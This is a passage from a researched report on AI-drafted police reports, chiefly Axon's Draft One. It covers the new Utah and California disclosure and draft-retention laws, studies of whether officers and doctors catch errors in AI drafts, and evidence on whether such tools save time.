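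The comparison is reasonable for the officer's own revisions, since few people would want a police department to keep every sentence an officer typed and then changed. But EFF has the better argument, because the first draft contains sentences the officer did not write, and a department can keep that draft without keeping any of his revisions.

Axon's main answer to concerns about transparency was its audit log, the software's record of who did what to a report and when. EFF found that the log recorded only three kinds of event involving Draft One: a request for a draft, a signature, and a change to the settings. A log from Bishop, California, contains only a request and a signature for one officer's use of the tool on 6 February 2025, so it doesn't show whether he changed any of the draft's wording.

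According to Axon's 2026 guide, the entries also include the recordings the officer used, his answers about the incident, whether he added dictation, and the full text of the statement he signed. These entries are better evidence of where a draft came from, but they still don't show what the officer corrected.

Many agencies could not find their AI-drafted reports. In September 2024, the Politico reporter Alfred Ng found that none of the seven agencies he surveyed could identify them. Lafayette's police later told EFF that they could not produce a list because the reports "are not searchable". The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office found its more than 3,000 reports by searching for the words "Draft One". This worked because the office requires a disclosure naming the product at the end of every AI-drafted narrative, which Lafayette does not require.

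Frederick's experience supports this. A sergeant there told Axon that the department could find its AI-drafted reports while the automatic disclosure was on, but not after turning it off. After Ng requested the reports, a Frederick administrator wrote to Axon, "We love having new toys until the public gets wind of them." An Axon representative first explained that finding the reports "wasn't a scenario we anticipated needing to make easy". Axon then exported a list from its internal records and later sent the department computer code for making one. Axon had known all along which reports its customers had drafted with AI, information the customers themselves lacked.

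Part of this criticism is now out of date. Axon's current guide describes a report that lists Draft One use for every officer in an agency. Axon's *Draft One*, a product card from 2025, says that customers can see how many drafts each officer generated and how many each submitted or copied. A police chief can use these figures to find out who relies on the tool, but not who corrects its mistakes.

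### Utah requires a notice and a certificate

Utah was the first state to legislate. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or SB 180, took effect on 7 May 2025. Its first part requires every law enforcement agency to have a policy on generative AI. The policy must tell employees which tools they may use and for what tasks, explain why reviewing the output matters, and warn them that violations may lead to discipline.

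The second part applies to any police report or other law enforcement record created wholly or partly with generative AI. The record must include a disclaimer that it contains AI-generated content, and its author must certify that he or she "has read and reviewed the report or record for accuracy".

The act therefore covers reports that officers write with ChatGPT as well as those from Draft One. But it does not require the agency to keep the first draft or an audit log. A defence lawyer in Utah should be able to learn that AI helped to write a report, but the act gives them no right to find out which sentences the AI wrote.

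### California requires the first draft

California's SB 524 goes further. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 October 2025, and it has been in force since 1 January 2026 as section 13663 of the California Penal Code. Kate Chatfield, who heads the state's public defenders' association, supported the bill, saying "Due process requires transparency" in a California State Senate press release.

Subdivision (a) requires each agency to have a policy that AI-assisted reports name every AI program used and state, "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." This information can go on each page or in the body of the text. The officer must also sign the report to verify that he reviewed its contents and that the facts in it "are true and correct".

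California's wording requires a stronger promise than Utah's certificate or Axon's default statement. Matt Gilmore, the Oklahoma City sergeant who did not remember hearing the colour of the suspects' car, could truthfully certify under Utah's wording that he had reviewed his report for accuracy. Under Axon's, he would have to say that the colour matched his recollection, which it did not. Under California's, he would have to vouch for the colour as a fact, though he could learn from the recording only what another officer had said about it.

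A California department that relies on Axon's default text will therefore not meet the law's requirements. The default statement covers the officer's recollection, not the truth of the facts, and it lacks the sentence that the law prescribes. This is easy to fix because Axon lets departments write their own statement and footer, but the department has to make the change.

Subdivision (b) requires the agency to keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report. An earlier version of the California bill would have required it to keep every draft. The final law is closer to the sensible middle position in the word processor argument because it preserves the AI's text but lets the officer revise without a permanent record of each attempt. Under the same subdivision, a draft is not the officer's statement, which affects how lawyers can use it at trial.

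EFF supported the law because judges and defence lawyers can compare the first draft with the signed report and see which parts the officer wrote. In the traffic stop, if the draft attributes the pouch to the driver and the signed report attributes it to the passenger, the officer caught the error. If both attribute it to the driver, the error was already in the draft when he began editing. The comparison cannot show whether he replayed the recording, relied on his memory or skipped the paragraph.

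Subdivision (c) requires an audit trail that identifies the person who used the AI and any video or audio that went into the report. It does not mention dictated or typed notes, which Axon does not store, so details that came from them remain hard to trace.

Subdivision (d) bars vendors from sharing, selling or otherwise using the information that police give them, except for the agency's purposes or under a court order. Vendors may still access the data for troubleshooting, reducing bias, improving accuracy or "system refinement". The last term is broad enough that a vendor could argue it covers much ordinary product development.

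The definitions in subdivision (e) leave another gap. They refer to systems that draft narratives from body or dashboard cameras, and systems that turn an officer's dictated report into a narrative. Typing notes into ChatGPT and asking it to write them up may fall outside both definitions, although Utah's law would cover it.

### How Axon changed the software, and who complies

In its July investigation, EFF said that Draft One could not comply with the California bill because it did not keep first drafts. Deleting them had been a business decision, which Axon reversed because of the law. It scheduled a retention feature for December 2025, a month before the law took effect, and explained in its guide that the feature supports new legislation.

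The feature saves the text as it was when the officer pressed Insert, before any edits, and marks it as AI-generated. It does not save the edited versions. Axon left it off by default so that departments could first update their rules on keeping records. It is available only to American police, so the testers in Essex and Kent and the officers in Fredericton, Canada, cannot turn it on.

A department can also turn on draft retention and still break California's law. The law requires the department to keep the first draft as long as the report, but one setting deletes the draft when the department deletes the recordings behind it. Departments may keep many reports longer than the recordings, and Axon warns those that do to leave the setting off. In Axon's records software, blacking out some of the narrative when partly sealing a case deletes the entire first draft, so anyone who needs the draft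 has to download it beforehand.

There is some evidence that agencies prepared for the law. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department summarised the new duties for staff in a newsletter dated 15 December, *Law Enforcement Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), and told them to comply from 1 January. The department was slightly stricter than the law because it asked for the AI notice on every page. The law also requires each agency to maintain a policy, but the newsletter said only that an addition to the department's manual or a field directive was "expected to follow".

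Evidence that officers comply is much harder to get. Section 13663 provides for no inspector or penalty, and California exempts police narratives from public records requests. Journalists and researchers therefore cannot obtain a set of reports there and check them for the notice, as EFF did in Palm Beach County. Breaches are more likely to be found in individual cases, when a defence lawyer asks for a first draft that the department should have kept.

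At the end of 2025, EFF predicted that many more states would regulate or even ban AI-written police reports in the coming year. The April update of *AI Law Center* (2026), a tracker run by the law firm Orrick, listed two laws on AI in government, one from Utah on provenance records for government websites and one from Washington on informing users when AI has created or altered content. A single monthly update cannot rule out a police report law elsewhere, but this one does not suggest that states are rushing to copy California.

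Utah tried to go further. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), or SB 205, would have required agencies to list the safeguard settings in each of their generative AI tools. The bill's examples included planted errors, minimum edits, AI notices and limits on types of crime. Agencies would have had to post on their websites whether they required each setting, did not use it, or let employees bypass it. The bill's sponsor, Stephanie Pitcher, also sponsored the 2025 act.

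The bill would have been easy to comply with, since an administrator can read the settings off a screen. Its force was limited, because an agency that ignored it could still have used the software and any evidence produced with it. The Senate passed it by 28 votes to none, according to FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), but the House struck its enacting clause on 6 March 2026, defeating the bill. Finding out whether a Utah department uses planted errors or a minimum edit may still require a records request. When EFF made such requests around the country, some agencies released their settings and others claimed an exemption.

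## Whether officers catch the errors they are asked to find

*AI is writing police reports* (Fradella and White, 2026) recounts an error that ABC News in Australia reported in October 2026. Draft One had written that a person with a hidden firearm had "previously made threats against" a woman's life. An officer trying the software on an old case checked the body camera footage and found that the woman had reported "no threats or anything like that".

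An officer can therefore catch a serious error in a fluent draft. But this officer was testing the tool and had gone back to the footage, while an officer working on a real report is usually under pressure to finish it. No published study has measured what share of errors officers catch in their own AI-drafted reports. In Axon's blind comparison, experts rated finished reports, so it did not measure what the officers had missed. The Federation of American Scientists calls the risks of AI-drafted reports "poorly understood". The closest evidence comes from experiments on memory, studies of doctors who work with AI output, and research on whether signing a statement changes behaviour.

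### Why checking differs from writing

An officer who writes his own report has to recall what happened, but an officer given a draft only has to decide whether it is wrong. In Warren, Michigan, officers piloting Draft One wrote as little as 10% of a narrative themselves, according to Fradella and White, so they only had to check the rest.

The two tasks differ most when the draft leaves something out. To find an omission, the officer has to recall the missing fact unprompted and then notice that the draft lacks it, which is much of the work of writing the report. *For the record*, a review of AI documentation in dentistry and wider healthcare, concludes from simulation studies that omissions may be particularly hard for reviewers to spot.

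Omissions are also common in the medical equivalent of Draft One, the "AI scribe", which listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, tested seven of these products on eight standard consultations and found that omissions were the most common type of error. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, compare several such audits, in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors. In their own audit the figure was 23%. They argue that differences in how researchers count errors could explain a spread that wide.

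People also leave things out when they write without AI. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* audited 50 AI drafts and found six omissions. Six doctors had written notes by hand for those same six cases, and 21 of their 36 notes lacked the item missing from the AI draft. The researchers took this as a sign that the missing items mattered little. A fair test of police drafts would need the same comparison, because an officer typing from memory might also have forgotten a bruise that the audio didn't capture.

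Rare errors are harder to find than frequent ones. People who search baggage images for weapons miss a larger share of them when weapons seldom appear, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. If Draft One put an error like the "bank pen" in every report, officers would read closely. An officer who has signed fifty good drafts has learned that close reading finds nothing, so he is likely to read the next one less carefully.

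A reader's confidence in a report doesn't show that he has checked it. The Oklahoma City sergeant who did not remember hearing the colour of the suspects' car still called his report "100% accurate", as quoted in Fortune (2024). Fluent writing may encourage this confidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, calls this plausible but found no study that had tested it directly.

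Replaying the recording may not reveal a transcription error to an officer who doesn't know the speaker's dialect. The ACLU cites studies in which speech recognition performed much worse on African American Vernacular English and other dialects of Black English, and says that misinterpretations of Black English have already hurt people legally. The officer may mishear a phrase the same way the software did, and then approve the sentence with more confidence than before the replay.

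### When the draft changes the memory

Checking a report from memory works only if the officer's memory stays the same while reading it, and psychologists have known since the 1970s that memory can change. Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people films of car accidents and then asked how fast the cars were going. People who heard the word "smashed" in the question gave higher speeds than people who heard "hit". A week later, the people who heard "smashed" were also more likely to say they had seen broken glass, though the film showed none.

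This is the misinformation effect, in which false information that a person encounters after an event becomes part of their memory of it. *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, discusses one explanation, which is that people remember a detail but forget where they got it. In the invented traffic stop, the officer might remember that the driver claimed the pouch but no longer know whether he heard this at the roadside or read it in the draft.

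In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) tested the effect with police reports. Their 432 participants read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident. Twenty-four hours later, some read an accurate AI-generated report of the incident and others read one that contained misinformation. They then took memory tests and rated their perceptions of what had happened.

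The misleading report significantly impaired participants' memory and changed how they saw the incident. Both effects were stronger in people who identified strongly with the police. The researchers tested two safeguards, actively monitoring the report for errors and watching body camera footage, and found them "largely effective" at reducing the harm. The same five researchers were more cautious in *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?*, presented at a conference in Barcelona in May 2026, where they described the safeguards as offering "partial protection".

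This is good evidence for officer review. Participants who looked for errors had only their memory of a text they had read the day before, and looking still protected them. An officer who checks a draft for errors is likely to correct more of the report and to remember events more accurately when testifying. The experiment also indicates that an officer who only skims the draft is exposed to its misinformation, and may be worse off than if he had never opened it.

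In Axon's default statement, the officer says he believes the report matches his recollection. If an error in the draft has altered his recollection, the two will match and he can honestly sign an inaccurate report. The statement would be stronger evidence if it covered what he remembered before he saw the draft, but he is not asked to record that.

It is uncertain how far the result applies to officers, because they differ from the participants in ways that could make them better or worse at finding errors. An officer saw and heard the event himself, so he should notice more discrepancies than someone who read a summary. He may also get the draft within minutes. Loftus and colleagues report that people accept misinformation more readily after a long delay, because the original memory has weakened and they are less able to detect a conflict. An officer who reviews the draft at once is therefore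 less likely to accept an error than one who leaves his reports until the end of the week.

Stress, fatigue and repetition, however, can make people more vulnerable to misinformation. Loftus and colleagues describe a study of military personnel who went through a harsh 30-minute interrogation during a training exercise. Despite their training, those who later received misinformation about it were vulnerable to it, in some cases misremembering who the interrogator was. Stress after an event can have the opposite effect. In another study, people who were short of sleep when they saw a crime formed more false memories of it, which is a concern for officers who write reports on night shifts. Repetition strengthens the effect of misinformation, especially when it comes in different forms. An officer may read the same false sentence in the draft and again before a hearing, then hear a prosecutor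 say it aloud.

Officers are also more likely than most people to identify strongly with the police, and the effects in the experiment were larger among participants who did. Spearing and colleagues did not test whether working officers respond the same way as civilians who identify strongly with the police, so this is only a reason for concern.

The experiment's safeguard was active monitoring, which a general caution about AI may not produce. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which 1,223 participants read a misleading article written by AI. Warning them beforehand lowered their trust in AI-generated information in general, but did not significantly reduce the article's influence on their reasoning. A disclaimer had no effect either. Correcting the specific false content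 did help. Axon's instruction not to assume that a draft is complete and accurate resembles the general warning. An instruction to check who made each admission, for instance, would be closer to the correction that helped, although these experiments measured reasoning about an article, not memory of an event.

Watching the footage is a stronger check, but it may matter whether the officer reads the draft first. Jones, Crozier and Strange (2017) considered someone who reads an officer's account of a disputed use of force, watches the officer's camera footage, finds that the two disagree, and later has to talk about the event. According to Discover, research with Deryn Strange as senior author found that false police reports and personal biases may change people's memory of such footage, so that they recall things that never happened. An officer who reads the draft before watching the video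 might be influenced in the same way. He could check disputed words more reliably with the video paused at them than from memory.

In at least one experiment, reading a false account did little harm. PsyPost reports that people who read a misleading summary recalled slightly more false memories than people in the control and honest conditions, but the difference could have been due to chance. A misleading chatbot that conversed with participants had a much larger effect. That finding is relevant to Draft One because Axon has added questions that the software bases on the transcript. If the software asked the officer in the traffic stop, "What did you do after the driver said the pouch was his?", that would be a leading question of the kind Loftus and Palmer studied, and he would see it before reading the draft.

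### What doctors catch and what they miss

Researchers have been testing how professionals handle faulty AI output for longer in medicine than in policing. The results vary widely and depend largely on the reviewers' task.

The worst results come from studies in which professionals must accept or reject an AI's answer. *Augmentation or erosion?* highlights an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but twelve of the other forty were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their share still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The test was harsh, because the AI erred on nearly a third of the cases that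 followed the trust-building phase.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that the accuracy of 46 physicians rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with a language model's help. But when a physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the correct answer only 65% of the time. That figure was 35% when the wrong advice came with a supporting citation and 92% when it did not.

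The citation result is directly relevant to Draft One, which shows the transcript beside the draft. In the traffic stop, the transcript contains the same mistake as the draft, even though it looks like a source. Only the audio is independent evidence, and it takes longer to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an algorithm as its output becomes harder to verify.

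Reviewers do far better when their job is to find mistakes. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test in which researchers introduced omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and confusions of left and right into 200 radiology reports. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and other radiologists, including trainees, caught 80%. *For the record* cites a similar gain for speech recognition notes, in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. However, many speech recognition errors leave a phrase that makes little sense, and a language model tends to rewrite such phrases so that they read naturally.

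Pathologists in a 2026 trial also resisted most of the wrong output they saw. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings (about 2%), and only 12 readings met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. This counts against the idea that rare errors always get through. The pathologists had the slide in front of them, but Dratsch's radiologists also had the mammogram, and the two studies don't explain why only the pathologists resisted most of the errors.

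Reviewing a police report is most like a doctor signing an AI-drafted account of a consultation they attended, and much less like reading slides or rating mammograms. The emergency department study comes close to that situation. One of its 50 drafts recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Six doctors each edited that draft. Five removed the false treatment, and the least experienced left it in. Six readings of one error cannot establish a catch rate, but recording a routine step that didn't happen is the kind of mistake that matters in a police report.

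Fox and colleagues found similar errors. They ran 142 consultations, most of them recorded and the rest written for the study, through three commercial scribes and had AI models search the resulting 565 notes for errors. Two of the three products produced notes of telephone consultations that described physical examinations. In one consultation, the clinician said that an examination was impossible over the phone, but the note described the rash as though someone had looked at it. A clinician who stopped to think would quickly see that this was false, but the examination section looks the same as in any other note, so nothing prompts the clinician to stop.

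Doctors do edit AI-drafted notes. In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, 30 clinicians in California said they corrected transcription errors, misidentified speakers and overconfident statements without evidence. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found substantial changes, often to details such as names and doses. But edits show only the errors that somebody noticed. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* has the same limit, because it asked physicians to rate 356 of their own AI-drafted notes for omissions, inventions and bias. Physicians cannot report errors they missed, so a survey like this will produce better ratings when reviewers are less attentive.

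Clinicians also discard many AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a Dutch study, 100 clinicians started from the draft for 58% of 919 messages, and they kept more than a tenth of the suggested text in fewer than half of those. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of the drafts. This independence is healthy, but rejecting a draft is more work for a police officer, who must then write a whole narrative instead of a few lines.

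One trial found no sign of copying. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers tried to distinguish notes by doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment from notes by doctors who hadn't, and did little better than chance. The doctors who received the assessment used it as a briefing and wrote their own notes. This is less like Draft One than like having officers write a first account before they see any AI text.

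Officers may be less able than doctors to catch errors from memory. A doctor usually leads a conversation with one patient in a quiet room, whereas an officer at a street incident may face six people, two of them shouting, and be watching somebody's hands when the crucial words are spoken. The officer may never have formed the memory that would expose the error. However, officers can replay video, and Dratsch's radiologists had no equivalent of that. On balance, the medical evidence suggests that a motivated officer with the recording open could catch most errors, and that the same officer reading to confirm a draft could miss a large share, although the sign-off would be identical in both cases.

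### Whether a signature makes people careful

Departments rely on the signature partly because they expect officers to read a draft more carefully if they have to sign it. There is some support for this in medicine, where the California clinicians gave reducing legal and liability risk as one of their main reasons for editing AI drafts. An officer who expects a defence lawyer to question him about a report has a similar reason to read it carefully.

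Experiments on signing are less encouraging, and the most famous paper on the subject has been retracted. *Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient* (Shu, Mazar and colleagues, 2012) reported that people filled in forms more honestly if they signed a declaration of truthfulness at the top instead of the bottom. Government agencies adopted the idea. In 2020 the same researchers and two colleagues published *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, which described five related experiments and a large direct replication, none of which showed a benefit. In 2021 the research-methods blog Data Colada showed that the data in the original paper's main field experiment, on the mileage that drivers reported to a car insurer, were fabricated. The journal then retracted the paper.

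This failure removes the best-known evidence that a small change to the form, such as moving Axon's statement from the end of the review to the start, would improve what officers report. It does not prove that a signature is useless, because the comparisons tested where people signed, and nearly everyone in them signed somewhere.

The evidence for explicit oaths is stronger. *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld et al., 2024) tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States who could earn more by under-reporting their income in a tax game. Ten of the oaths raised honest reporting, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points, and the other eleven did not reliably do so. Wording matters, but researchers in the field were poor at predicting which oaths would work best. A department that writes its own sign-off statement shouldn't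 assume that stern language is effective.

The tax game also measured honesty, while sign-off requires officers to notice errors. Its players knew their income and chose whether to lie about it. An officer who misses a misattributed sentence is not lying, and making him more honest would not help him see it. An oath could deter him from certifying a report he knows he hasn't read, but these experiments don't show whether it would make him read better, because none of them had participants look for errors in a text somebody else had written.

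### An illustrative calculation

Even without a measured catch rate for officers, a department can work out what different rates would imply:

errors left = reports × share with a material error × (1 − catch rate)

A material error is one that could affect a decision in the case, such as a false admission. The calculation uses a hypothetical agency that drafts 10,000 reports a year with AI and, for simplicity, assumes that no draft has more than one material error. The catch rates come from medicine and are only rough guides: about 90% for senior radiologists looking for planted errors, 65% for physicians who had been right before they saw wrong advice, and 35% for the same physicians when the advice carried a citation.

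| Share of drafts with a material error | Left at a 90% catch rate | Left at 65% | Left at 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 175 | 325 |
| 10% | 100 | 350 | 650 |
| 30% | 300 | 1,050 | 1,950 |

The shares in the first column are also assumptions. Nobody has published a figure for police narratives, and the tests on British body camera footage counted faulty events and speaker labels, not faulty reports. The 30% row is close to what Fox and colleagues found in medical notes, 31.3% of which had at least one verified failure. When they re-examined a sample of the notes, the share with a failure ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard they applied. A low error rate reported by an agency is therefore hard to interpret unless the agency explains what it counted.

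A more accurate model can leave more errors in signed reports if officers check its drafts less carefully. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 drafts contain a material error and officers catch 90% of them, which leaves 100. If the vendor halves the number of flawed drafts to 500, but officers stop expecting errors and catch fewer than 80%, more than 100 will remain. At a 65% catch rate, 175 would remain. It is unknown whether vigilance falls that far, and the lung pathology trial gives some reason to doubt it.

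An average catch rate also does not show which errors remain. Suppose 1,000 errors are split evenly between obvious ones, like the frog, and plausible ones, like the driver's admission. If officers catch 95% of the obvious errors and 30% of the plausible ones, they catch 62.5% overall. Of the 375 errors left, 25 are obvious and 350 are plausible. The review has removed nearly all the errors that might have made a supervisor or prosecutor distrust a report, but left most of the plausible ones.

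## Time saved by drafting and time spent on checking

An officer needs time to catch errors that sound plausible in a draft, but saving time is the main reason departments buy the software. In October 2026, the Daily Press reported that Axon's website still claimed Draft One halves the time needed to write a report.

Officers could check AI drafts carefully and still save time, because writing reports themselves is slow. They can spend three to four hours a day on paperwork, according to a survey of more than 11,000 police professionals cited by the Missouri Sheriffs' Association (2025). Matt Gilmore, the Oklahoma City sergeant whose draft took eight seconds, would normally have spent 30 to 45 minutes writing up his search, according to Fortune. At 200 words a minute, he could read a 700-word draft in under four minutes, spend ten minutes on corrections and ten more replaying doubtful passages,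 and finish in about 24 minutes.

The officer could not replay the whole recording, which ran for nearly an hour. Playing everything to rule out an invented statement can take longer than writing the report himself, so checking takes no more time than AI drafting saves only if the officer knows which passages to doubt.

### The Manchester trial

The best evidence on time comes from *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024), a randomised trial in Manchester, New Hampshire, a city of about 115,000 people. It assigned 42 patrol officers to use Draft One and 43 to write reports as usual. Ian Adams is a criminologist and former police officer, and Matthew Barter is a lieutenant in the Manchester department. The team pre-registered its hypotheses and methods before collecting data, so it could not choose a favourable analysis afterwards. The study had no funding.

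Training centred on a 17-minute video, which taught officers to describe aloud what they did and saw, and stressed that they must verify the draft. The researchers then used time stamps from the department's records system to measure how many minutes passed between an officer opening a new report and submitting it for review, for 755 reports. This measure does not depend on anyone's impression of speed, but it includes time spent on forms and interruptions as well as writing.

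In the main analysis, reports in the AI group took 29.7 minutes less on average, with a standard error of 39.6 minutes, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from 107 minutes saved to 48 minutes lost. The researchers had planned the trial around the department's past reports, whose durations had a standard deviation of 47 minutes. Durations in the trial varied more than ten times as much because a few reports took extremely long. This could happen when an officer opens a report, leaves for another call and submits it the next day.

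The researchers therefore repeated the analysis without the longest reports. The intervals below follow from their estimates and standard errors.

| Reports included | Average time without AI | Estimated change with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 755 | 111 minutes | 30 minutes less | 107 less to 48 more |
| Without the longest 5% | 47 minutes | 3 minutes more | 4 less to 10 more |
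| Under four hours | 51 minutes | 2 minutes more | 6 less to 10 more |
| Under one hour | 30 minutes | Under 1 minute more | 3 less to 4 more |

Excluding reports that took a long time to write can hide a real saving. If Draft One cut a report from 70 minutes to 50, the last row would include it but exclude a similar 70-minute report from the control group. Another analysis avoids this problem by keeping all 755 reports, and it uses the logarithm of the time to reduce the influence of extreme values. It found that reports in the AI group were written about 2% faster, with a plausible range from roughly 20% faster to 20% slower. A comparison of 6,084 reports over a full year also found no significant effect.

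These results make it unlikely that Draft One halved the time for a whole report, though it may have saved 10%. They are weaker evidence about the narrative alone, because officers also have to enter details of every person they spoke to and every item they collected, which Draft One did not do for them. When Axon launched the product, it quoted an officer who said that his agency's users spent 82% less time on report writing. That figure could fit the trial's result if it described only the narrative and the narrative took less than about a quarter of the total time.

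Adams and colleagues suggest another reason for the lack of time savings. Many officers already use templates for common calls, so filling in the gaps in an AI draft may not be much faster than filling in a template.

Editing also took time. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) quotes a Forbes investigation that found Manchester officers spent significant time removing irrelevant information, fixing inaccuracies and adding important facts the software had missed. "It was just easier to type the report themselves," Barter told Forbes. The department stopped using Draft One in 2024. Departments want officers to make these corrections during review, but the trial measured only time, so it does not show how many errors the officers caught.

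### Why half the officers thought they had saved time

After the trial, Boehme, Adams and colleagues surveyed the department's patrol officers and supervisors for *Writing at the speed of hype* (2025). Of the officers assigned to Draft One, 48% said it had saved them time, but the group's views of its effect on speed did not differ significantly from the control group's. This suggests that their answers reflected expectations as much as experience. Supervisors thought the reports had improved, but the ACLU reads later assessments by experienced police managers as evidence of a step backwards.

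Adams told RTI that the officers who reported saving time were wrong, and attributed their answers to confirmation bias. That claim is too strong to make about any individual officer, because an average near zero could mean that some officers saved time while others lost it. But he is right to advise police chiefs not to be surprised if staff say they love the tool and that it saves time, while the department's records show no saving.

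Barter thinks officers mistook reduced effort for saved time. "It's a lot less thinking to do," he said in Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?* If he is right, officers will report time savings in surveys whenever software makes the work feel easier. The reduced effort could also weaken officers' review of the draft. Adams, who has taught report writing to officers, expects them to remember less of a report they reviewed than of one they wrote.

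### The extra minutes in Hertfordshire

In Hertfordshire, where ADA drafted witness statements from video calls with victims of domestic abuse, officers took longer with AI than without it. Using the force's own figures, Walley and Glasspoole-Bird found that when a call led to an investigation, officers using ADA spent six more minutes on the call and 48 more on administration. When a call did not involve a crime, they spent two more minutes on the call and 12 more on administration. The evaluators put the combined increase at 18.5 minutes per incident, or between 43 and 67 minutes per shift.

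The increase was 54 minutes for investigations, the serious cases in which accuracy mattered most, and 14 minutes for other calls. These average out to about 18.5 minutes if roughly 11% of calls are investigations, the same share that the evaluators say needed a statement.

These figures are weaker evidence than the Manchester trial. Few incidents involved ADA, they were not randomly assigned, and officers were still helping to develop the software. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird also suggest that calls may have been longer because officers took more care to get all the relevant information.

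The project's error log lists the kinds of errors officers had to look for. ADA described a woman as having average height and brown hair, although the witness had given no description. It also wrote that the weather had been clear and that nothing had blocked the witness's view, though nobody had said so. Such details are easy to miss because witness statements often contain them. The developers quickly fixed many early faults, but then traced some new errors to those fixes.

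The drafts were also harder to read than statements written by officers. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird compared 14 AI statements with eight by officers, using test transcripts and closed cases. The AI statements averaged fewer grammar errors (3.9 against 8.8) but scored lower for reading ease on the Flesch scale (53 against 63). Their sentences were shorter, but they used longer words, such as "expulsion" and "consciousness". Officers had to replace words like these to restore the witness's voice, as well as correct the facts.

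In one comparison, an officer's report and ADA's draft from the same interview differed on a small factual detail. The officer wrote that a man knocked the phone out of the witness's hand during an emergency call, while ADA wrote that he took the phone and disconnected the call. The evaluators thought a diligent officer could end up rewriting half the text in the sample they examined, and they doubted whether an officer under time pressure would check the detail about the phone.

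Individual officers had very different experiences. One with dyslexia reported "huge" time savings and could pay more attention to witnesses because they didn't have to type notes. Another found that editing a disjointed draft took longer than writing the statement from scratch. Cases that went to court also created work after the statement was finished, because the force had to account for at least three additional documents, including earlier versions.

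### Anchorage and Lafayette

Anchorage had a similar experience with Draft One during a free 90-day trial that ended in November 2024. Early (2024) reported in *Anchorage police not moving forward with using AI to write reports* that Deputy Chief Gina Burington told a city committee the department had hoped for significant time savings, "but we did not find that to be the case". Reviewing the drafts used up time that officers had saved on writing. Officers also had to add whatever they had seen but not said aloud. Burington said the department might reconsider as the technology improves. Without published figures, Anchorage's account is useful but can't count as a second measurement of the time saved.

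Axon has a separate tool, Form One, for some of the data entry that Draft One leaves to officers, such as filling in names and addresses. If it worked well, it could remove one of the likely reasons Manchester saw no time savings.

Many officers in Lafayette, Indiana, found that Axon's Form One wasted time, according to emails that Forbes obtained and Techdirt quoted in July 2026. After seven months of testing, officers complained that it recorded names and licence plates incorrectly even when someone stated them clearly in the footage. One officer wrote that a simple form that used to take 30 seconds now took three minutes. Axon replied that Lafayette had early access to an unfinished product.

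The complaints do not show that Draft One has the same problem, but they show why AI may save little time on short entries. To check a licence plate, an officer has to find the correct number and compare it with what the software entered. Once he has found the number, typing it himself takes only a few seconds.

### The savings that departments report

Other departments report large savings from Draft One. Most of the figures below come from Axon's *More time for what matters* (2025).

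| Agency | Reported saving | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fort Collins, in Axon's advertising | 82% | Officers' own reports, according to Adams |
| Fort Collins, during testing | 67% | The department's estimate |
| Leon County Sheriff's Office | 61%, from 24.6 to 9.46 minutes | A 90-day trial; Axon does not describe the method |
| Campbell, California | 50% | Not stated |
| Boulder | 30 minutes per report | 26 officers; method not stated |
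| Draft One users overall | About 22 minutes per report | 2.2 million minutes over 100,000 reports, from a user survey |

Axon lists the 67% figure under independent studies by agencies. Denver7's *Fort Collins police testing artificial intelligence to speed up report writing time* presented it as an estimate while 46 officers were still trying the software. In *How AI is being used in police stations to help draft reports*, Duffy and Williams report that a Fort Collins sergeant later estimated the time saved at nearly 70%, and that one officer said a report that might have taken him 45 minutes now took ten. Unlike Manchester, Fort Collins did not publish a comparison with randomly chosen officers who worked without the tool.

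The agencies also seem to measure different things. Boulder's saving of 30 minutes per report is more than the 24.6 minutes that Leon County's reports took to write by hand. Colorado departments told Westword that Draft One frees 30 to 40% of an officer's time. Axon itself says that reports take up to 40% of that time, so a saving that large would eliminate most or all of the report writing.

Some of the savings may still be real. Officers who write long narratives without templates may have more to gain than the officers in Manchester did. A detective told the US Department of Justice that Oklahoma City officers compared AI drafts with their own reports before the department started using Draft One, and that about half the drafts needed no changes. An officer could sign drafts that good quickly without missing an error, though the draft and his own report might both omit the same fact.

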